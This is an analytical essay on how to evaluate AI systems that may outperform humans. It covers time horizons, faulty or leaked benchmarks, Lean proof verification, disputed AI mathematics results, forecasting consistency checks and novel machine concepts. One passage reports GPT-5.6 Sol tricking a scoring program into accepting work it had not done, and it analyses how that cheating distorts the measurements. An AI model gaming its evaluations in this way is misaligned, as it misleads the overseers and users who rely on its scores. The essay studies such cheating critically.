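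The research nonprofit METR asks how long a task can be, in human working time, before a system fails at it half the time. METR calls this length the system's 50% time horizon. Its tasks, mostly in software, range from a few seconds to many hours. For many of them, METR paid people with relevant skills to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the others it estimated a time. The system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

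p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p(t) is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

Suppose that h is eight hours and k is 1, so the system succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, since 1/(1 + 2/8) = 0.8, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. An employer who can't check the work would care more about the five-minute figure than the other two. METR publishes both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

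People fail at some of these tasks too, but METR's times include only their successful attempts, so a time horizon does not compare the success rates of people and AI systems. Margondai and colleagues interpret the measure as showing that systems are behind people and catching up, since professionals routinely carry out projects much longer than any measured horizon.

Measurements of long time horizons rely on very little human data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 31 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only a handful of them. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

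In June, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how its cheating was scored. In some attempts, the model got the scoring program to accept its work without doing the task as intended. Counting those attempts as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

A small invented example shows how one set of attempts can produce such different answers. Say that a system tries ten tasks of 16 hours each, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. With k = 1, the formula rearranges to h = t × p/(1 − p):

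| Rule for cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4 of 10 | 11 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | 32 hours |
| Counts as success | 8 of 10 | 64 hours |

Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule for anyone who needs the work done. Excluding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the system would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't do. When cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was behind Claude Mythos Preview. Under either of the other two rules, it was far ahead of every earlier measurement.

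Two models' scores on the same test may cover different sets of tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks and Anthropic's on 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Including those nine tasks could erase the lead only if Fable got nearly full marks on them and averaged less than about 25% on the other 113.

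### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A system writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject some correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

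These two faults push scores in opposite directions, and together they favour memorising fixes over being able to write them. A programmer who fixes all 500 bugs properly may lose points on the 82 if her fixes aren't in the form the tests require, while a model that has memorised the original fixes will pass. The best systems already scored about 80% in December 2025, and anything much above 84% could partly reflect memorisation. As further evidence of memorisation, Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that models given only the description of a bug could name the file that contained it far more often for projects in SWE-bench than for other projects. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

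Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, had even more errors. A corrected version, published in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. In July 2025, the best score on the original 50 Tier 4 problems was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

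The errors in FrontierMath probably made early systems look worse than they were, because a slip in one research-level calculation follows no pattern that a system could learn, as the wrong answers in SuperGLUE did. Leakage is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. Epoch withholds some of them as a check. A system that misses only one problem in 43 must have done well on the withheld problems too, as long as the corrected set still includes them.

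Nobody has published a human baseline for Tier 4. In 2025 Epoch held a contest on easier FrontierMath problems for eight teams of mathematicians and other specialists. The average team solved 19% and all the teams together solved about 35%, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. Whether the model outperformed the humans therefore depends on whether it is compared with the average team or with all the teams combined. Astra's Tier 4 score is impressive because of what we know about the problems, but there is no score from a group of mathematicians to compare it with.

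### From many high scores to general competence

Companies and commentators often generalize from results like these. They reason that because a system outscores people on science questions, puzzles, games and mathematics, and because these tests are a fair sample of the abilities that matter, the system is probably better than people at most other things.

With people, a similar inference works reasonably well. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can predict a good deal. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI systems to the same degree, and the three versions of ARC-AGI give a reason to doubt it. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026:

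| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Inkling 2 Small's superhuman score on one test was a poor guide to its score on a similar one. It scores more than 20 points above the average test-taker on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, where the average tester scored about 48% on the somewhat easier public games. The two tests should be unusually similar, because the same foundation designed both to measure how well someone copes with unfamiliar problems. A better harness tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and might well help Inkling 2 Small, but even a tripled score would be far below the average tester's.

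The tests are also unrepresentative, because they favour short, clearly stated computer tasks with checkable answers, which are easy to grade. Many of them reward knowledge, and Romero and colleagues found that current systems rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities, although their scales depend on estimates by language models. Margondai and colleagues give examples from outside this range. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. In an earlier comparison on AI research problems, the best systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the systems when both had 32 hours.

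That second example may well be out of date, a problem with most evidence of this kind. Margondai and colleagues list performance on ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages, because systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025 and were still far below people at the end of that year. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. ARC Prize also says that, before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected that systems which learned to finish the games might still need many more actions than people. Astra proved that expectation wrong within six months.

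Sceptics can object that a rising score doesn't show which ability has improved. When Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the gain and that training aimed at such tasks was a plausible cause. The objection has some merit, but each new test weakens it. ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones by design, and three companies now have systems that score above 97% on the test as a whole.

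Both sides can be right, because they are arguing about different things. The record shows that it is a mistake to predict that AI systems' current weaknesses will last, but not that the tests sample the abilities that matter. Designers build each new test around something that current systems fail at, so both the low first scores and the high scores a year or two later are weak evidence of a system's overall ability.

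A better sample would start from what people do rather than from what machines can't do, and OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to this. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and judged the results without knowing who had produced them. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals 70.9% of the time and called this expert-level performance, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. This figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 65% if judges called 30% of the comparisons ties. The result therefore suggests that GPT-5.2 was at least level with the professionals on this test, which OpenAI ran itself.

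GDPval also tells the system clearly what to produce, whereas in many jobs working that out is a large part of the work. In AppSci-Bench the client, played by another language model, explains what it needs only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best system tested, uncovered about 65% of the requirements and scored 59.1% overall on a measure that counts the worst of three attempts. The models also judged their own work poorly, and in 65% of attempts they scored nearly perfectly on tests they had written themselves but much worse on the real ones. Srivastava and colleagues didn't give the job to any human engineers, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

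## Results that no human can grade directly

People wrote the answer keys for most of the tests described so far. Once a system is more accurate than those people, a higher score no longer means greater ability. As with the faulty questions in SuperGLUE, a system that repeats the key's mistakes can outscore one that answers correctly, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring model might discard the better one.

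Open problems in mathematics and questions about next year's elections have no answer key. Researchers can still check some proposed answers, though each method leaves something unchecked.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding the prime factors of a 200-digit number can take years of computer time, but anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. Some mathematical discoveries are also hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed by another such map, and credited Claude Fable 5 with a part in finding it. Other mathematicians could check the counterexample by calculation, regardless of how it was found. But as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, most open problems ask for a proof of a general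 statement, so there is no example to check in this way.

Mathematicians can often follow a proof that they couldn't have found, but checking it takes a lot of work. First Proof, a contest for AI systems on unpublished research problems, used thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions in its second round. Expert opinion can also change. After the first round, OpenAI conceded that a proof it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

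AI reviewers are faster than human reviewers, but their agreement is weak evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but another AI checking tool, OSVerify, then found an error that broke the proof. Similar models may well overlook the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

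### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the statement is true given those axioms, unless Lean itself has a bug. This holds whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof, and even if no one can follow the argument.

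The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. An AI system could disprove it with a valid proof, but the rule would still hold in ordinary algebra.

Specialists make mistakes of this sort too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 recent theorems in Lean by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, and reviewed each one carefully. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For seven more, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind library of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted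 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

Such mistakes can turn a correct proof into a misleading claim. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems, and all nine proofs were valid. But only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. The answer to another depended on what "density" meant, and two remain open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant.

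*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. Palomar also has an AI system review whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one. Under its policy, this does not count as expert review.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

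p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factorisation and Lean accepted its proof, although the original written argument was still wrong.

They found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, by proving that solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean result needs five more, so it doesn't establish the paper's estimate. Elsewhere the Lean proof uses a different argument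 from the paper's.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). One valid proof of the right statement is enough to support a claim about performance. Mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or build on its intermediate results still have to check it separately.

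### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, picked them from the 652 still open. He wanted problems whose solutions would be worth a paper in a leading journal if a person had found them.

A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A program called Comparator then checks the proof in a separate, sealed environment. It rejects the proof if the system has altered the conjecture, changed a definition that the conjecture uses, or assumed the result as an extra axiom. These checks rule out the obvious ways to cheat, but people still have to check the original statements. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

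For the results that accompanied Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved five conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of them in all six attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt is a rather noisy measure of what the model can do.

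These scores probably understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a correct argument gets no credit until the model has written it in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page written proof. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through a large release by OpenAI that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 17 solutions aren't a benchmark score because they didn't all come from one model working within the $300 limit.

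A problem can remain open simply because few people have tried it, so solving one isn't necessarily superhuman. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to familiar techniques. He chose these 68 partly to avoid such problems, and most have had decades of attention. Nobody has measured how mathematicians would do on them in 72 hours. I expect they would score close to zero, in which case two out of 68 would be superhuman under those conditions, though it wouldn't make Astra better than a mathematician who can spend five years on one problem.

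### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them in an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

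About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 215 lack one. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could be wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and revised 14 more. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to its own audit.

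Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this doesn't estimate the error rate, since hardly anyone could have read the rest in a day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a closer check by OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks most of the results in the October release will turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

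Even a claim that a result has been formalised needs checking. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result. It warns that the labels were based on the files and their descriptions, which doesn't establish that the code runs. In two families where it inspected the Lean code, the code covered only part of what was claimed.

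Independent experts have so far checked only a small part of the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Other readers struggled to understand the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

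For now, it seems reasonable to accept a result that has a complete Lean proof and a formal statement that specialists have checked. The other results are unrefereed preprints, though probably better than most unrefereed work from strangers. An unpublished proof deserves less trust than either. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved part of another million-dollar problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, so other mathematicians couldn't check it.

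### Forecasts and events

Forecasts can be graded without anyone knowing the answer in advance, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

Luck matters a great deal, however. Suppose that each of 50 unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 60%, so their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. The worse forecaster will still finish ahead about 22% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 230 events. Real tournaments often include several questions about the same war or election, which makes luck matter even more.

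The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people and AI systems. An AI system that wins a season has forecast those events better than every other entrant, and errors in an answer key can't explain the result. But the winner of a large field has usually been lucky as well as good, so high finishes over several seasons are better evidence of superhuman forecasting than a single win.

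### Consistency checks

Some mistakes show up before the event. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of those numbers is wrong. Let t be the right probability of a win, given what anyone could know, and let p and q be the two forecasts. Then

|p − t| + |q − (1 − t)| ≥ |p + q − 1|.

Here the right-hand side is 0.2, so at least one forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more. We can tell this without knowing t or which forecast is worse.

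Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They looked for rules that people can be sure of even when they can't judge the answers themselves. In chess, for example, if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, reflecting the board from left to right doesn't change who is winning, so an engine should evaluate both positions alike. They found a chess engine that evaluated equivalent positions in opposite ways, although it played far better than the people testing it.

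One forecasting test used sports records. The world record for the 100 metres can only stay the same or get faster, so a forecast for 2030 shouldn't be slower than one for 2028. GPT-4's forecasts sometimes broke this rule.

Such tests can show that a system is wrong somewhere, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is right, because a system can be consistently wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts herself about whether something will happen, but her forecasts are useless. A chess engine that overrates knights by the same amount on every board would always pass the reflection test.

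*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, later measured inconsistency in money. Suppose the forecaster who said 60% twice pays 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the candidate wins, and 60p for another that pays £1 if she doesn't. A trader who sells both tickets receives £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever happens, for a guaranteed profit of 20p. The larger this guaranteed profit, the less consistent the forecasts are. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy, although the link might weaken if developers started training models to pass the tests.

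### Correct results that may not be new

None of these methods shows that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, but other people had already solved the problems.

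FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this, because Bloom chose problems that had attracted a lot of attention and none of the tested models had training data from after June 2026. Even so, a model can solve an open problem by combining ideas already in print, so a new theorem may contain no new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom say it can take experts some time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. The claim that a model has produced a new concept is separate and has its own tests.

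In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results from an internal version of Astra. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reported that experts objected that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The experts' complaint was about credit and novelty, which a Lean proof doesn't address.

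The argument over Navier–Stokes is harder to settle because it concerns unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. A literature search can't show who is right, but records of what the model and its developers had access to might.

There is also some doubt about how the model produced the October results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland said people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Even a flawless Lean proof doesn't settle this, because it records only the finished argument, not who or what contributed to it.

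## What makes a machine concept new to humans

Nobody has a complete list of a neural network's concepts or of the concepts people have, so researchers can't check whether a machine concept is new by searching the literature, as mathematicians can for a theorem. Whether the concept is new therefore depends on what counts as a concept and how different it has to be from ours.

### What M and H contain

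The picture of machine and human knowledge as overlapping sets, M and H, comes from a 2022 conference talk by Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she said the overlap should ideally be as large as possible. In another talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, she said M − H, the part only machines know, could be huge.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their chess study, also includes in both sets the capabilities that knowledge makes possible. With such broad definitions, M − H can contain things that aren't concepts. For example, computers have worked out the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. Nobody could memorise more than a tiny fraction of those results, but each one is a win, a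 loss or a draw, and people already have those concepts. The complete table isn't a concept under Schut and colleagues' definition either, because a concept has to be a minimal, useful unit of knowledge.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition, in which a machine concept is any property whose value for each input is fixed by some function of the machine. Examples are "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires". A network with a million neurons has at least a million such concepts, most of them probably uninteresting. This definition lets researchers study a concept before they can describe it, because they can run the function on any input and see the result.

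Novelty requires a comparison with human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and machines appear to share would turn out to differ on careful inspection. If two concepts had to agree on every input to count as the same, almost every machine concept would be new. So would many human ones, because two readers rarely agree about every film review. A more sensible rule allows some disagreement. Let d(f, g) be the share of inputs on which a machine concept f and a human concept g give different answers. Then f is new if

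d(f, g) > ε for every human concept g,

where ε is roughly how much people disagree with each other. Suppose two readers disagree about whether a review is positive 8% of the time, and a network disagrees with each of them 7% of the time. For most purposes, the network has the ordinary concept of a positive review. If it disagreed 30% of the time, its category might be new, or it might match a different human concept, such as "well written".

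We also can't sort concepts by where they came from. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's concept of a good answer is partly human, since people chose how to train and prompt the model.

### Better results from old concepts

Schut and colleagues describe three routes to superhuman ability: more computation, new reasoning over old ideas, and knowledge that people lack. Only the last could require a new concept, so superhuman performance alone can't show that a system has one.

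A machine can even outperform an expert by copying her judgements. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, using the same scores. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although they contained no concept that the clinicians didn't already have. People have off days and judge similar cases differently, while a formula applies the same weights to the scores in every case.

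To see what else might explain a machine's success, suppose that people have concepts g₁ to gₙ, and write the machine's judgement of a case x as

v(x) = w₁g₁(x) + … + wₙgₙ(x) + r(x),

where the w's are weights and r is whatever the weighted sum leaves out. If r is close to zero, the machine is using human concepts, perhaps with different weights. A program that judges a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and gives blood pressure twice as much weight as doctors do, has a different opinion but no new concept.

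If r isn't close to zero, the machine may be combining old concepts in a new way. For example, high blood pressure might matter much more in smokers, which no weighted sum of blood pressure and smoking can express. Or r might be an artefact that predicts the right answer only because of how someone collected or processed the data. The case for a new concept is strongest when the machine relies on r, r still predicts the right answer on data from elsewhere, and no short combination of human concepts reproduces r.

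The combination of human concepts has to be short, because otherwise nothing would be new. Any property of a digital photograph is some combination of the brightness of its pixels, and people have the concept of brightness. A combination also isn't new just because nobody has used it before. Five yes-or-no concepts give 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, and a rule can answer yes or no in each, so there are 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. People have used hardly any of them, and most would be useless.

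The difference between a combination and a concept is partly one of degree. Checkmate combines simpler ideas (the king is under attack and no legal move saves it), but chess players treat it as a single concept because they need it all the time. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective. A complex chess idea may resemble familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage, and still be new in how it applies to particular positions. They add that describing a new idea in words will make it sound like old ones, because the words already have meanings.

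### Move 37 again

Move 37 was probably not an artefact. It worked against one of the world's best players, and KataGo, which was trained differently, also rates it highly. But Go players already knew about shoulder hits and influence along the fourth line. AlphaGo may have given influence more weight than they did, or accounted for how the move worked with stones elsewhere on the board. Either would explain the move without a new concept. Fan Hui understood the move quickly once he had seen it, which also suggests that familiar ideas can explain much of it.

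AlphaGo may still have had a new concept, but one move can't show that it did. A concept should apply to many positions, so the claim would be much stronger if someone found other positions in which the same internal pattern led to similarly surprising moves. If people could predict those positions by giving more weight to influence, a new concept wouldn't be needed to explain them. Without evidence from other positions, move 37 is a weak example of something in M − H, although it is the one usually given.

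### Telling a patient's sex from the back of the eye

In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks could predict a patient's sex from a photograph, which eye doctors did not know how to do. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network scored the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time.

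Sex is not a new concept, so if the network had one, it was the visual property it used to tell the photographs apart. High accuracy doesn't show what that property was, and it could have been an artefact. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017) found an artefact of this kind when it examined claims that computers could tell someone's sex from the texture of the iris. Accuracy was much lower than earlier studies had suggested once the tests allowed for make-up and no one's photographs appeared in both training and testing.

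In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how men's and women's retinas differ. They trained their own network to recognise sex from retinal photographs, studied images highlighting what it responded to, and listed 14 possible differences. Nine of these appeared in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine held up in another set. In men's eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker.

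They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before the training and did significantly better afterwards. This is good evidence that at least part of what distinguishes the photographs is real anatomy that people can learn to see. But vessel length, branching and darkness are old concepts. The doctors learned that these properties differ between the sexes and how to use them together. That is new knowledge, and arguably a new combination, but it doesn't require a new basic concept. The five differences may not account for all of the network's accuracy, so the network could also be using something less familiar.

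### Patterns in images that people don't notice

Image classifiers provide a better candidate for a concept foreign to humans. A change too small for people to notice can make a network that recognised a panda in a photograph classify it as a gibbon instead. Images altered like this are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the change works because it adds a pattern that does help to identify the other category in ordinary photographs.

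They treat a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. If y is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when

E[y f(x)] > 0,

meaning that on average it points to the right category. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

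An invented example shows how a feature can be useful and almost invisible. A small colour photograph with 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose that, on average, each number is above a midpoint in photographs of frogs and below it in photographs of dogs, in both cases by 2% of the number's normal random variation. One number alone identifies the animal 50.8% of the time. If the random variations are independent, adding up all 3,072 numbers identifies it 87% of the time. Nobody would notice this pattern, yet an attacker could reverse it by changing each number by 4% of its normal variation.

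To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a standard set with ten categories so that a trained network assigned it to the next category on the list. They then gave it that label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog was labeled "frog". They trained a new network on these photographs, whose labels all looked wrong to people, and tested it on ordinary ones. If the new network had learned only what people see, it would have called dogs frogs and scored close to zero. It got 43.7% right, when guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something about frogs from the tiny changes.

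Critics objected that the changes had passed on what the first network had learned, so the second was indirectly learning from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the information. Their reply seems right for this experiment, but it doesn't show that every adversarial example contains a useful feature. One attack fools its target network 98.6% of the time, but its altered images fool another network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Training on the first attack's images doesn't teach a network to classify ordinary ones.

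It is harder to say whether non-robust features are knowledge about frogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they were much less useful to networks trained without labels, and suggested that they are more like shortcuts for one kind of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some are small patterns that mean nothing to people by themselves but are connected to visible features, which makes them less foreign than they look. Others are quirks of a dataset, unconnected to anything people would recognise.

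In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that some of these features may be artefacts, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, rather than real properties of the objects or random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener who didn't know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who does know can use the drop to work out the train's speed. Weather radar measures the speed of approaching rain in a similar way.

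On this view, a non-robust feature might predict frogs reliably and still mislead anyone who took it for a property of frogs. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of where such features come from before they decide which to discard, and he doesn't claim that all of them are artefacts. He also warns against dismissing a feature because it seems unnatural, drawing on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future time or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone can't explain why we expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a preference for categories that served their ancestors well. Networks don't have that history, and in some fields their categories might work better than ours.

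Non-robust features are the strongest of the three examples, since networks use them and people normally don't. But the difference may lie more in eyesight than in understanding. People can understand the sum of 3,072 tiny differences, and software could display it beside each photograph. People also have some sense of what networks respond to. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people several kinds of adversarial images and asked which labels a computer would choose, and the participants guessed correctly well above chance.

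### Concepts that people could never have

People may be able to understand a machine concept that is new to them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term "alien concept" for a machine concept that matters to the system's behaviour but that people could not come to understand. If a system relied on many alien concepts, attempts to explain it to people would fail however good the tools were.

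Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important for a system's behaviour, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory. Both apply only to systems that contain implicit explanations and belong to a certain "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to others to define.

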